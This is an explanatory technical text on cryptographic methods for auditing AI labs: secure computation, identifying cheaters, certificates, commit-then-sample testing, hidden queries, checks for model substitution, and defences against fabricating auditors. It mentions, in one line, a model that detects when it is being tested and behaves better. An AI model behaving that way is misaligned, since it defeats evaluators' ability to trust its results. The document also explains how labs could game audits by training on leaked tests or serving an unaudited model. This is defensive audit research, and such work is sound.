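ε = (1 − 1/ℓ) × (1 − 2^(1−m))

Three copies and three pieces per bit give 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, and ten of each give about 0.9. With two copies, the product is close to 1/2 only when m is large enough to bring the second factor close to 1.

Suppose that ε is 0.9 and the auditor reports no cheating. This means that the auditor would have caught a tampering lab at least 90% of the time, not that the result has a 90% chance of being correct. If one lab in ten tampers, about 91% of audits raise no alarm, and undetected tampering occurs in up to 1% of all audits, so up to about one clean report in ninety is wrong. The regulator can use this estimate only if it trusts the auditor, because nobody else saw the check.

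### Detecting tampering without finding the culprit

Protocols with full security against malicious participants catch practically every deviation, many of them by using authentication codes. *Cheater Detection in SPDZ Multiparty Computation* (Spini and Fehr, 2016) explains how this works in SPDZ, a fast protocol that protects an honest participant even if all the others cheat.

Suppose the model has failed 30 times. Nobody knows this yet, because the count exists only as three shares that add up to it. Say that the lab holds 17, auditor A holds 45 and auditor B holds −32. The participants also hold shares of a secret key α, which none of them knows, and of a tag γ, which equals α times the count. If α is 7, the tag is 210. (A real protocol calculates modulo a large prime number q, so α can take any of q values.)

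To reveal the count, everyone announces their share. If the lab announces −5 instead of 17, the total comes to 8 and the model seems to pass. The participants then check the total against the tag:

y = γ − α × 8 = 210 − 56 = 154

A correct count would give y = 0, while an error of d in the count gives y = −αd. To cancel that term, the lab would have to know α, and its chance of guessing α is one in q. Each participant calculates its piece of y from its shares of γ and α, and commits to that piece before anyone reveals theirs, so the last to reveal cannot choose a piece that makes the sum 0.

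Everyone now knows that the count is false, but not who falsified it. Shares look like random numbers, so the lab's −5 is no more suspicious than A's 45. If there were only two participants, the honest one would know that the other had cheated, but Spini and Fehr warn that with three or more, one saboteur can make the computation fail without being identified, and can do it again on the next attempt. The regulator would learn that the audit produced no valid verdict, but not which of the lab, A and B was responsible.

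A protocol that detects more cheating may not be better at identifying the cheater. The standard definition of covert security requires the honest participants to agree on who cheated. Scholl, Simkin and Siniscalchi (2022) point out in *Multiparty Computation with Covert Security and Public Verifiability* that protocols against malicious participants typically omit this requirement when most participants may be dishonest, because it adds a lot of overhead. An audit protocol that detects only half of all cheating but identifies the cheater in those cases could deter a lab more than one that detects all cheating but never identifies the cheater.

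### Naming the cheater

Identifiable abort adds the name: if the protocol stops without a result, all honest participants agree on at least one cheater.

One way to find the cheater is to replay the protocol. A participant's messages depend only on its inputs, its random numbers and the messages it has received. If everyone commits to their random numbers at the start and reveals them after a failure, the others can recalculate what each participant should have sent.

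But this can point to the wrong participant. Suppose B sends A a false message. A follows the protocol, uses the message in its next calculation and sends the result to the lab. When the lab replays the protocol, A's message does not match what A would have sent if everyone had been honest, so A looks guilty. Scholl and colleagues found this flaw in a 2008 protocol by Vipul Goyal, Payman Mohassel and Adam Smith, which could detect cheating among several participants but not always identify the cheater. If participants sign all their messages, A can clear itself by showing the signed message it received from B.

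A full replay also reveals everyone's inputs. This does no harm in the preparatory phase, where protocols like SPDZ do most of their heavy computation, because the participants are only generating random shared values that will later hide the real data. Once the model and prompts enter the computation, the participants need a way to find the cheater without revealing that data.

Spini and Fehr use commitments to the shares, which the participants already have from the preparatory phase. If a check fails, everyone broadcasts their shares, and the others compare these with the commitments. Because this comparison is slow, the protocol uses it only as a last resort.

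In the fast version of SPDZ, participants send their shares to a single member of the group, who adds them up and reports the total. If the total is wrong, this member can accuse another participant of sending a false share. The accused can deny it, and nobody else saw the message. Spini and Fehr's protocol puts both on a list of suspects, without deciding who lied, and repeats the disputed part with someone else adding up the shares. The protocol divides the computation into about as many blocks as there are participants and repeats only the block in dispute, so the repeats at most double the work. If everyone ends up on the list, the protocol stops. Each honest participant then knows of at least one cheater, though they may not all know of the same one.

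More recent protocols identify cheaters by revealing other data instead of inputs. In *Cheater Identification on a Budget*, by Baum, Melissaris and colleagues, every pair of participants has its own authentication codes. When a check fails, the participants who verify the codes disclose the random numbers behind them. This exposes the cheater without revealing anything about the model or the prompts. *Secure Multiparty Computation with Identifiable Abort via Vindicating Release*, by Cohen, Doerner and colleagues, lets participants open selected commitments in a fixed order, so that honest participants can show that they did not cheat.

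### Why blame needs a broadcast channel

Suppose the lab tells A that B never sent its share, but B tells A that it did. A cannot tell who is lying. If B has to post the share on a public bulletin board instead, everyone can see whether it is there.

Baum, Orsini and colleagues note in *Efficient Constant-Round MPC with Identifiable Abort and Public Verifiability* that any protocol with identifiable abort can be used as a broadcast channel. The participants run the protocol on the trivial task of giving everyone a copy of one sender's message. If it finishes, they all have the same message. If it aborts, they agree on a cheater, exclude it and try again, or use a default message if the cheater was the sender. Either way they all end up with the same message, which is what a broadcast channel provides. Private messages alone cannot provide such a channel when a third or more of the participants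 may cheat, so identifiable abort then requires a bulletin board or verified signing keys. With signing keys, each broadcast takes a number of rounds that grows with the number of participants, so a bulletin board is faster if one is available.

In older protocols, naming the cheater was costly even when nobody cheated. The general method from the 1980s requires a zero-knowledge proof with every message. Newer protocols mostly collect evidence and examine it only after a failure:

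- Spini and Fehr's protocol is about as fast as ordinary SPDZ if everyone is honest. It slows down substantially only when a participant cheats so openly that all the others can identify it.
- In the protocol by Baum, Melissaris and colleagues, each participant sends about 2(n − 1) numbers for each multiplication in the main computation, where n is the number of participants. With a lab and four auditors, this makes eight. The fastest protocol they compare it with needs four, whatever the number of participants, but cannot identify cheaters.
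- Cohen and colleagues calculate that their method adds roughly 50% to the data sent and three rounds of messages if nobody aborts, and roughly 100% and six rounds if someone does.

These amounts are small compared with the resources that secure computation itself requires, so there is little reason to leave cheater identification out of an audit that already uses secure computation.

However, the protocol guarantees only that the honest participants agree on who cheated, and the regulator does not know which participants are honest. If the lab and B are both dishonest, they can tell the regulator that A cheated, while A accuses the lab. A regulator that went by majority vote would punish A.

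### Turning a cheat into evidence

Even a complete record of the protocol may not help A, because without signatures an outsider cannot tell whether A invented it. Asharov and Orlandi raised this problem in *Calling out Cheaters* in 2012. They were especially concerned about a powerful company cheating a much smaller partner, whom nobody would believe without proof. A small nonprofit that audits a leading AI lab is in a similar position.

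Covert security with public verifiability adds two algorithms, Blame and Judgement, to the protocol. An honest participant who detects cheating runs Blame to turn the evidence into a certificate. Anyone can then run Judgement on the certificate, which returns the cheater's identity if the certificate is genuine and "none" if it is not. The protocol must ensure that, except with negligible probability, Judgement identifies the cheater from a genuine certificate and nobody can make a certificate that incriminates an honest participant. All participants register their signing keys beforehand, so that a signature identifies whoever made it.

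Signing every message would not be enough. If a lab learned that the auditor wanted to open a bad circuit, it could stop replying, and the auditor would suspect the lab but have no signed evidence. A certificate could also reveal the accuser's secrets. In one of Asharov and Orlandi's examples, the accuser can prove the cheating only by publishing a decryption key, which the cheater then uses to read the accuser's private input. A dishonest accuser might even construct a false key that makes an honest participant's signed message decrypt to something the protocol forbids.

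Asharov and Orlandi prevent the lab from escaping by means of a signed oblivious transfer, in which the receiver gets one message of its choice together with the sender's signature on it:

1. The lab sends ℓ scrambled circuits and signs them.
2. It prepares a package for each choice the auditor could make. The package for circuit 3, for example, opens all the circuits except number 3 and contains the keys for the lab's input to number 3. The lab puts all ℓ packages into the transfer.
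3. The auditor picks a number at random and receives the package for it. The signature covers both the package and the number. The lab does not learn which number the auditor picked.
4. The auditor checks the opened circuits. If one is wrong, the certificate consists of the signed circuit and its signed opening. The regulator can rebuild the circuit from the opening and see that it is not the one everyone agreed on.

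The lab must decide whether to risk the check before it can know the result. It can still refuse the transfer, but at that point it has learned nothing from the cheat. The signature has to cover the number because otherwise the lab could put the same harmless package in every slot, and the auditor could not prove that the lab had answered a different question from the one the auditor asked. Asharov and Orlandi also prove that the certificate reveals nothing about the auditor's private input. Their protocol is only slightly slower than the version without certificates.

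Damgård, Orlandi and Simkin's *Black-Box Transformations from Passive to Covert Security with Public Verifiability* extends the approach from scrambled circuits to any two-participant protocol that is secure against semi-honest participants. Each side simulates m imaginary participants, divides its input among them, and lets the other side secretly look inside t of them. A side that cheats must do so through at least one of its imaginary participants, so the other side catches it with probability t/m. As long as t is smaller than m, the input stays hidden. Baum, Orsini and colleagues mention a two-participant protocol whose certificates take up fewer than 400 bytes.

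Because a public scandal hurts more than a private quarrel, certificates also allow a lower ε. Let U_c be the value to the lab of cheating successfully, U_h the value of an honest audit, and U_f the value of a failed attempt to cheat. The lab does better by being honest if

ε > (U_c − U_h) / (U_c − U_f)

Suppose U_c is 10 and U_h is 0. If only the auditor would find out about a failed attempt, U_f might be −10, and ε would have to exceed 1/2. If everyone would find out, U_f might be −90, and ε would only have to exceed 1/10. Using two copies of the circuit and two pieces per input bit gives ε = 1/4, which would deter the lab only in the second case.

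*MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security* (Agrawal, Gascón and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to machine learning. In its example, a company commits to a model that an authority has certified as fair, and users get predictions from it through a secure computation. The company might prefer to switch to a more accurate but unfair model, and in the paper's experiment, changing one parameter was enough to produce one. The protocol computes a short fingerprint of the model during the computation, based partly on a random number from the user, and exposes a switch with a probability just below 1/2. It ran up to 60 times faster than a check with a standard fingerprint. Committing a model of a million bits took less than 15 minutes, but the largest language models are millions of times bigger.

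### Certificates with several auditors

When there are more than two participants, Scholl and colleagues use time-lock puzzles to stop a cheater from backing out. A time-lock puzzle is an encrypted message that anyone can open, but only after a certain amount of computing time. The participants run the preparatory phase k times. For each run, every participant locks the random numbers it used into puzzles and signs the puzzles. The participants learn only afterwards which run they will keep and which k − 1 they will check. If the lab then stops responding, the others solve its puzzles and get the evidence anyway. Nobody has to solve any puzzles if everybody is honest. The deterrence factor is 1 − 1/k, so three runs give 2/3 and take about three times as much work as a protocol without protection against cheating.

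These certificates do not cover a participant that stops sending messages, because a signature on a sent message cannot prove that another message was never sent. Scholl and colleagues settled for security with abort instead of identifiable abort because, to prove to an outsider that a message never arrived, the participants would apparently have to publish the entire record of the protocol. A public bulletin board with deadlines can make a missing message visible to outsiders. If the lab had to post its share by noon and the board shows no post, the regulator can see this without asking anyone, although it still has to decide whether the lab cheated or its server crashed.

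A valid certificate against the lab lets the regulator conclude that whoever controls the lab's signing key broke the protocol's rules. This conclusion holds even if A and B both side with the lab, so the regulator does not have to trust either of them.

The regulator can conclude much less without a certificate. The lab may have cheated and escaped detection by chance, and ordinary covert security then allows it to read all the prompts and dictate the verdict. *Robust Publicly Verifiable Covert Security* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with protocols that limit what a cheater can learn, guarantee a correct result and add little overhead. The certificate may also be missing because the auditors are part of the conspiracy and do not want to accuse anyone.

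### Checking a result when nobody is honest

If the lab and both auditors collude, they can skip the tests, agree on 8 failures and publish that number. *Publicly Auditable Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Baum, Damgård and Orlandi, 2014) describes a protocol designed to let outsiders detect even this. Anyone who has the public record can check that the result is correct, even if every participant was dishonest. This property is called public auditability, though some papers also call it "public verifiability". The regulator can therefore demand proof that the result is right instead of waiting for an honest participant to prove that someone cheated.

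Authentication codes cannot provide a proof that outsiders can check, because checking a code requires the same secret key as creating one (Bontekoe, Karastoyanova and Turkmen, 2023, *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing*, a survey of 37 schemes). An outsider without the key α cannot check the tag on the failure count, and participants who pool their shares of α can make a valid tag for any count.

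Baum, Damgård and Orlandi therefore add a public commitment to each shared value. They use a type of commitment that people can add up without opening it. A commitment to the number x, made with the random number r, has the form

C(x, r) = gˣhʳ

where g and h are fixed public values, and all calculations take place in a large finite group. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum:

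C(x, r) × C(y, s) = C(x + y, r + s)

Suppose the bulletin board holds a commitment to 12 failures on A's prompts and another to 18 failures on B's. Anyone can multiply the two commitments to get a commitment to the total, 30. To publish the total, the participants have to open this product, and they cannot open it as a false total such as 8 unless they know which power of g equals h, which the scheme assumes nobody can work out. Multiplying the secret numbers, rather than adding them, requires the participants to post extra values. An outsider can then follow the whole computation from the committed inputs to the verdict without seeing the model or the prompts.

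The main phase of the protocol takes about twice as much work as in ordinary SPDZ. The outsider also has to go through the record of the entire computation, which would be enormous for a large language model.

Public auditability protects only correctness, so privacy still requires at least one honest participant. This hardly matters in the running example, because if the lab and both auditors are dishonest, no honest participant has any data in the computation. It would matter if the auditors were processing someone else's data, such as conversations users had shared with them for testing. Dishonest participants can also refuse to produce a result. Baum, Orsini and colleagues address this by combining public auditability with identifiable abort, so that an outsider who reads the bulletin board can either confirm the result or identify a cheater.

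If the check succeeds, the regulator can conclude, without trusting the lab or the auditors, that the model the lab committed to failed at most 10 times on the prompts the auditors committed to. The regulator cannot learn from the record whether the lab sells that same model or whether the prompts were a serious test.

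## How can an audit make sure that the lab submits the real model?

Suppose the lab in the running example submits a second, very cautious version of its chatbot to the audit, and the regulator certifies a model that the lab never meant to sell. Secure computation alone cannot prevent this, because even the incorruptible person in the ideal world would test whatever model the lab handed over.

A trusted human auditor with access to all the data has the same problem, as Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024), in *Holding Secrets Accountable*, point out. Participants may alter their data, by accident or on purpose, between the day the system used it and the day of the audit. An audit therefore has to settle three separate questions about the model:

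- Is it the model that the lab deploys? A lab can submit one model and serve another.
- Did the lab fix it before seeing the tests? If not, the lab can fit the model to the tests.
- Does a pass predict how it will behave on new prompts? The tests may be too few, or too unlike real use.

Confirming that a lab sells the exact model it submitted does not make the audit score valid. If the lab trained that model on leaked tests, the score does not show how well the model would do on tests it hasn't seen.

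### The order of the steps

An audit can address all three questions with four steps in a fixed order.

| Step | What it achieves | What goes wrong without it, or out of order |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The lab commits to the model | Fixes what is under test | The lab chooses or adjusts its model after seeing the tests |
| 2. The auditor draws fresh tests | Makes the tests independent of the model | A pass reveals nothing about other prompts |
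| 3. The lab proves its score on those tests | Ties the score to the committed model | The lab answers with another model or reports a false count |
| 4. The lab ties later answers to the same commitment | Ties the certificate to the product | Customers get a model that nobody audited |

The lab should post the commitment on the public bulletin board. The commitment also has to cover everything else that shapes the model's answers, such as the system prompt (the lab's standing instructions to the model) and any output filter. Otherwise the lab could pass the audit with a strict filter and later switch it off without changing the weights.

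Swapping steps 1 and 2 is a common mistake, and an easy one to make because every cryptographic check still succeeds. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026), a company that audits another's model typically discloses the test data to the model's provider, and nothing forces the provider to finish the model first.

### When a correct proof certifies a bad model

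Luck and colleagues showed that a dishonest provider can manipulate an audit if it knows the test data before it has to commit to a model. In their experiments, the provider could obtain a certificate for a model that was over 99% accurate on the audit data but under 30% accurate on fresh data from the same source. The provider did not switch models, and the zero-knowledge proof was valid because the model did score over 99% on the audit data. In a second set of experiments, models that looked almost perfectly fair in the audit treated two groups of people in nearly opposite ways outside it. Knowing a small fraction of the tests was enough to distort the result, and standard statistical comparisons between the training data and the audit data regularly failed to detect the manipulation.

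Most of these experiments used decision trees, which classify a case by applying a series of simple rules and are far smaller than a chatbot. The evidence for neural networks is preliminary. But the reasoning has the same gap for any model, because a proof about one fixed set of tests doesn't establish how the model would do on others.

Luck and colleagues then examined nine published schemes for certifying models and found six of them at least partly vulnerable. In three, the provider chose the data used for certification. The other three become vulnerable if the auditor uses a public dataset, an option their designers had suggested. Of the three schemes that held up, two use real customers' queries. The third makes the provider commit to its model before the client reveals the tests. It also requires both sides to put down a deposit, and the provider loses its deposit if it cannot or will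 not prove the promised accuracy. Luck and colleagues stress that the cryptography in the six vulnerable schemes is sound, but it proves a narrower statement than a regulator needs.

Their own security definition supplies the missing statement. Let p be the share of all relevant prompts on which the model would fail, and let p̂ be the share of the auditor's sample on which it does fail. The regulator cares about p, but the auditor can measure only p̂, so the definition needs a margin of error, δ, around the regulator's limit, t:

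- A good model has p ≤ t.
- A model passes the audit if p̂ ≤ t + δ.
- A pass guarantees that p ≤ t + 2δ.

A secure scheme must be complete, which means that a good model has only a small probability of failing. It must also be binding, so that the lab cannot change the model after committing to it. Finally, it must be zero-knowledge, so that the auditor learns nothing about the model except that it passed.

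The fourth property, which Luck and colleagues call relaxed knowledge soundness, is new. It requires that a lab which passes must actually have a model that matches the commitment and satisfies p ≤ t + 2δ. To make "have" precise, the definition calls for an extractor, an efficient procedure that could recover such a model by running the lab's own proving program many times. For every cheating strategy,

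Pr[the extractor recovers a model with p ≤ t + 2δ] ≥ Pr[the lab passes] − κ

where κ is a small error. If a lab had only bad models, the left side would be essentially zero, so its chance of passing could be no more than about κ. Earlier definitions had the same form but referred to the score on a given dataset, and a lab that knew the dataset could satisfy them with a bad model.

Steps 1 to 3 of the table form the protocol that Luck and colleagues propose, which they call commit-sample-prove. They show that it meets the definition with any commitment scheme and any proof system that have the standard properties. The argument depends on the order. Once the lab has committed, the model is fixed, and the tests are random draws that do not depend on it. A bad model can then pass in only two ways: the lab defeats the cryptography, or the sample happens to contain unusually few of the prompts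 on which the model fails. The probability of such a lucky sample is at most

2e^(−2nδ²)

for n tests. The same formula limits the chance that a good model fails. With 10,000 tests and a margin of 2 percentage points, or 40,000 tests and a margin of 1 point, both errors stay below 0.1%.

The proof assumes that the auditor draws every test independently from the kind of prompts that matter, and that the lab cannot predict the draw. An auditor who leaks or invents tests breaks this assumption, and the lab's commitment does not prevent this. Some properties also lack a suitable test set. One of the nine schemes certifies that a lab trained its model with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the model reveals little about any one person in the training data. The lab chooses that data, so the auditor has no fresh sample to draw. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person in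 the dataset could sign their own record, but they leave open how to do this efficiently and whether it would stop every form of manipulation.

### How many tests an audit needs

The formula above works for any failure rate, so its bound is looser than necessary when failures are rare. With 40,000 tests and a limit of 1%, a model can pass with failures on 2% of the sample, and the formula guarantees only that the true failure rate is at most 3%. A direct calculation gives a much tighter bound.

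Suppose that the auditor draws n prompts independently and the model fails on none of them. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the auditor needs enough tests to make this chance at most 5% for a model that fails exactly 1% of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The auditor therefore needs 299 tests. The 95% means that a model at or above the limit would pass at most one time in twenty. Like the deterrence factor ε, it is not the probability that a particular clean result is right.

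Requiring no failures at all is strict. A model that fails on 0.5% of prompts, half the permitted rate, gets through 299 tests without a failure only 22% of the time. Larger audits can allow some failures at the same level of confidence: one in 473 tests, or four in 1,000. The audit in the running example allows ten, so if a model just passes, we can conclude only that its failure rate is below about 1.7%.

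Multiplying 0.99 by itself 299 times is correct only if the tests are independent. If the auditor writes 30 prompts and rephrases each of them ten times, a model may well handle all ten versions alike. If it always does, the 300 tests provide only as much evidence as 30, and a model with a 1% failure rate passes 74% of the time.

The tests must also be independent of the model, so an auditor cannot reuse them. In the commit-sample-prove protocol, the lab sees the prompts when it proves its score. It can then train its next model on those 299 prompts until it will almost certainly pass them all, whatever its failure rate on other prompts. Keeping the prompts secret and announcing only "pass" or "fail" slows this down but does not stop it. If a lab submits 14 variants that each fail on 1% of prompts, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is slightly above 50%.

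Luck and colleagues identify three ways to keep tests fresh. Auditors can collect new tests for every audit, hide the tests from the lab with secure multiparty computation, or test continuously on what users ask. New tests require money and experts' time, and continuous testing gives no assurance before release, when a regulator may want it most.

The results of even 300 fresh tests apply only to prompts of the same kind. People who want help with a cyberattack keep rephrasing their prompts until one works, so a model that fails on less than 1% of the auditor's prompts may still help nearly every determined attacker. The right order of steps also does not help against a model that detects when it is being tested and behaves better as a result.

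### Hiding the questions from the lab

If a lab cannot tell which answers count in an audit, it has to behave well on all of them. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) builds an audit on this idea. The paper cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta had monitored Japanese regulators' searches for scams in its public ad library. According to the report, Meta then ran the same searches and deleted the ads that came up, which made the problem look smaller than it was.

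Their audit checks whether a model that makes yes-or-no decisions, for instance on loans, says yes about equally often to two groups of people. If the lab knows the test cases, hiding a difference takes very little effort. It has to change at least

(d − ε) × n_min

answers, where d is the true gap between the groups' approval rates, ε is the gap the auditor tolerates, and n_min is the number of test cases from the smaller group. With 200 cases from each group, a lab that is 1 percentage point over the limit can pass by changing two answers out of 400.

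To catch such changes, the auditor mixes in some check items, cases for which it already knows the model's real answer, perhaps because it asked the public version of the service. But five check items would catch two changes among 400 answers at most 2.5% of the time. The protocol of Godinot and colleagues makes the lab change more:

1. The lab and the auditor agree on a large set of candidate cases.
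2. The lab answers all of them and commits to the table of answers.
3. The auditor secretly picks a random subset, including the check items, and fetches those answers by private information retrieval. For each one, it sends an encrypted list with a 1 in the position it wants and 0 everywhere else. The lab multiplies the list by its table without decrypting anything and returns the result, which the auditor decrypts to a single answer.
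4. The auditor calculates the gap on its subset and compares the check items with the answers it already had.

The lab learns nothing about which cases the auditor picked, and the auditor sees no more answers than in an ordinary audit. The commitment prevents the lab from changing the table during the audit. Retrieval takes about a millisecond per query for a small table and under four seconds for an 8-gigabyte one, not counting preparation.

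Godinot and colleagues calculated the effect on three datasets for a lab that wants to hide half of its gap. The most favourable case compared racial groups in data on criminal defendants. With 50 check items, an ordinary audit caught the manipulation 68% of the time, and an audit with hidden queries caught it 90% of the time. With five check items, the figures were 11% and 21%. The detection rate roughly doubled in the other cases too, but it didn't always reach a useful level. In a dataset of social media posts where the smaller group made up 8% of the data, it rose from 1.5% to 2.8% with 50 check items.

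The doubling is partly due to the choice of scenario. In the ordinary audit, the lab knew the test cases and could reduce its gap to exactly the permitted level. With hidden queries, it needed a safety margin in case of an unlucky sample. In these examples, the margin was so large that the lab had to remove its whole gap, twice as much as in the ordinary audit. With a larger hidden sample, the lab would need a smaller margin, so hiding the queries would raise the detection rate by less.

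Hidden queries also allow a form of input substitution, because the lab commits to answers rather than to a model. The lab could fill in the whole table using a better-behaved model, and only the check items could reveal this. It also knows the candidate set, so it can train on all of it before the next audit. Godinot and colleagues mention a stronger design in which the lab runs a committed model on encrypted questions, but they consider it too slow for most purposes. An improvement that takes less computation would be to have the lab commit to its model before it sees the candidate set and prove that the answers in the table came from that model.

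### Tying the deployed model to the audited one

A lab has several reasons to serve a different model after the audit. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives the example of a provider that replaces a safety-trained model with a variant that refuses less, to please its users. Another provider might have a certificate that it trained its model only on licensed data, and then switch to a model that performs better. Some substitutions are not malicious, such as using a smaller model when traffic is heavy. Substitutions also seem to be common. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites earlier work by Gao and colleagues, who tested services offering Meta's openly available Llama models and found that a third of the services deviated from the published weights.

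The strictest remedy is to require a zero-knowledge proof with every answer, showing that the committed model produced it from the customer's question. This takes a lot of computation for large models, so several recent proposals are less strict. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the lab publishes a hash of its model (a short fingerprint that serves as a commitment). With every answer, it also sends the user a commitment to the numerical scores from which the model chose each token (a word or part of a word). An auditor later picks some answers at random, and the lab has to prove that they are consistent with the committed model. Even for the largest open models, the lab needs to store only about a kilobyte per token, and it can delete the record after a set period.

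The calculation for test prompts also applies to these spot checks. If the lab uses a different model for 1% of its answers, and each check reliably exposes a substitution, 299 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The lab must not know in advance which answers the auditor will pick. The checks also have to cover ordinary customers' conversations, since a lab could serve the certified model only to accounts it suspects belong to auditors.

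Checks that need less computation give weaker guarantees. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* catches a lab that runs the wrong model and commits to an accurate record of the computation, but it isn't guaranteed to catch a lab that fabricates the record. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) has the lab commit to a trace of the patterns active inside the model. With 96 probe questions, this method detected every substitute tried on three open models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. The result is statistical and covers only those substitutes, so a better-disguised one might go undetected.

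Confirming which model is running is hardest for an outsider who sees only the answers. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that models of the same family can differ so subtly that a provider can mask the difference with instructions or by editing the output. Asking the same question twice and comparing the answers is not enough to detect a substitution, because an unchanged model may also give two different answers.

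A lab may make honest changes, such as revising its system prompt, adjusting how randomly the model picks its words, or storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory. According to *CertClaim* (2026), existing tests either flag honest providers after such permitted changes or miss models derived from the claimed one, and making the tests more tolerant does not solve both problems. The paper proposes listing the permitted configurations in the claim itself, so that the auditor can check whether any single one explains all the evidence. The regulator would then have to decide at certification which changes the lab may make freely and which require a new commitment and a new audit.

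### Receipts for later audits

Sometimes an audit becomes necessary only after deployment, when a customer complains about a decision. The lab might then submit a corrected model and claim that it was in use all along. Arc, a system presented by Lycklama and colleagues in 2024, uses receipts to prevent this. It is meant for cases such as several banks training a credit model together without showing each other their data.

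During training, the banks commit to their data, and the computers that run the training commit to the finished model. These commitments, with signatures from those involved, form a receipt. When a customer gets a decision, the system extends the receipt with commitments to the customer's data and the decision, and the model's owner signs the result. The customer keeps this extended receipt. Before an audit, everyone enters their data again, and the audit starts only if all of it matches the receipt.

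Recalculating the commitments inside a secure computation would be slow, so Arc compares one number instead. It treats a list of data x₁, x₂, …, x_d as the coefficients of a polynomial:

g(z) = x₁z + x₂z² + … + x_d zᵈ

The owner commits to this polynomial at the start. At the audit, the participants pick a random number β, calculate g(β) from the data the owner has now entered, and require a proof that the committed polynomial has the same value at β. Suppose the original data were 3, 1, 4 and the owner now enters 3, 2, 4. At β = 5, the original list gives 15 + 25 + 500 = 540 and the new one gives 565, so the check fails. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, and in Arc the participants pick β from so many possible values that a false list has practically no chance of passing. Because g(β) would reveal something about the data, the owner adds a random number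 that it has also committed to. Lycklama and colleagues found the method to be up to 10,000 times faster than earlier approaches, with commitments up to a million times smaller.

If the data do not match, whoever entered them is at fault, because an honest customer accepts only a receipt with valid signatures and proofs. Arc also requires identifiable abort during the audit, so a bank cannot disrupt an investigation into its own data without being identified. But the receipt goes back only to the first commitment, so a bank that supplied false data for training can supply the same false data to the audit, and the data will match.

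## What if auditors invent results or work for the lab?

Commitments and receipts can hold a lab to one model, but someone still has to supply the tests and report the results. A dishonest auditor can choose easy tests, leak the tests to the lab in advance, score answers falsely, report only the tests the model passed, or invent results. It can use these methods to pass a bad model, or to fail a good one to help a competitor.

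False audit reports are routine in some industries. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied Gujarat, India, where industrial plants chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. When independent agencies repeated the measurements, they found that 29% of audits had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Auditors often charged less than the required measurements cost, so some had probably not taken them. Brundage and colleagues note that audits generally have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud. They conclude that an audit regime must either state which kinds of deception it does not cover, or combine very deep access and intensive testing with strong deterrents against misrepresentation.

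### Protocols that trust the auditor

Many audit protocols treat the lab as the only possible cheat. If the auditor is dishonest too, each loses something different:

- **Fresh tests.** In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving that a language model meets a stated goal, the auditor chooses the test data after the lab has committed to the model. An auditor who leaks the tests earlier defeats the purpose of this order.
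- **Hidden queries.** An auditor who tells the lab which answers count undoes the protection that the method of Godinot and colleagues provides.
- **Certificates of cheating.** An auditor who works for the lab will not issue any.
- **Public auditability.** Outsiders can still check the calculation, but it may start from invented numbers.

### Two fabricators among 22 auditors

Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, examined what dishonest auditors can do when many auditors pool their results. Hospitals or employers, for example, may each have a small set of sensitive cases that they cannot share. Each auditor runs its own cases through the lab's model and reports only four counts: the number of cases from each of two groups (A and B), and the number in each group that received a positive decision (a and b). The auditors add up all the counts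 and calculate

gap = a/A − b/B

The model counts as fair if the gap lies between −0.05 and 0.05.

In one experiment, a small open language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, judged whether online comments were toxic. It flagged 20.8% of comments that mentioned Christians and 43.6% of those that mentioned Muslims, a gap of about −0.23. Twenty honest auditors would find this gap. Fabricators then joined them, each reporting as many comments as the largest honest auditor, all about Muslims and none flagged. Two fabricators moved the measured gap into the fair range, and a third pushed it past zero.

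The honest auditors had 17,622 comments about Muslims, of which the model flagged about 7,700. Adding about 12,200 invented, unflagged comments lowers the share flagged from 43.6% to 25.8%, which is within 5 percentage points of the share for Christians. Nobody else can see an auditor's comments, and an honest auditor might have comments about only one group, so a single false report does not stand out.

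### Comparing each auditor with its own past

Biswas and colleagues' defence, AUDITOPUS, splits the audit into rounds. In each round, every auditor runs 300 new cases and signs its updated counts, which limits how much anyone can invent at once. Honest auditors then compare each new report with the same auditor's earlier ones, because an auditor who draws cases at random from a fixed collection should report similar proportions every time.

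The comparison covers three proportions: the share of cases from group A, and the rate of positive decisions in each group. For each one,

z = (s − mp) / √(mp(1 − p))

where p is the proportion in the auditor's earlier reports, m is the number of new cases, and s is how many of them have the property in question. The largest of the three deviations, ignoring the sign and capped at 8, is the suspicion score S. The report then counts with weight

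w = 1 / (1 + S)²

Suppose a fabricator first reports 75 positive decisions out of 150 in group A, and then 150 out of 150. The deviation is 75/√37.5, or about 12, so S is 8 and the weight is 1/81. At that weight, the fabricator's 300 new cases count as fewer than four.

Biswas and colleagues tested this on the comments and on a set of short biographies, which another small model used to guess people's occupations. All the models were unfair. Between 1 and 19 fabricators joined 20 honest auditors, and in every round each fabricator adjusted its numbers to bring the gap as close to zero as possible.

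| | No defence | Median | Trimmed mean | AUDITOPUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies: unfair model passes | 97% | 24% | 41% | 3% |
| Biographies: average error in the gap | 0.158 | 0.135 | 0.090 | 0.034 |
| Comments: unfair model passes | 97% | 48% | 59% | 26% |
| Comments: average error in the gap | 0.156 | 0.180 | 0.171 | 0.034 |

AUDITOPUS reduced the average error by 78% on both datasets. The median and the trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme values, did worse because they also discard results from honest auditors with unusual data.

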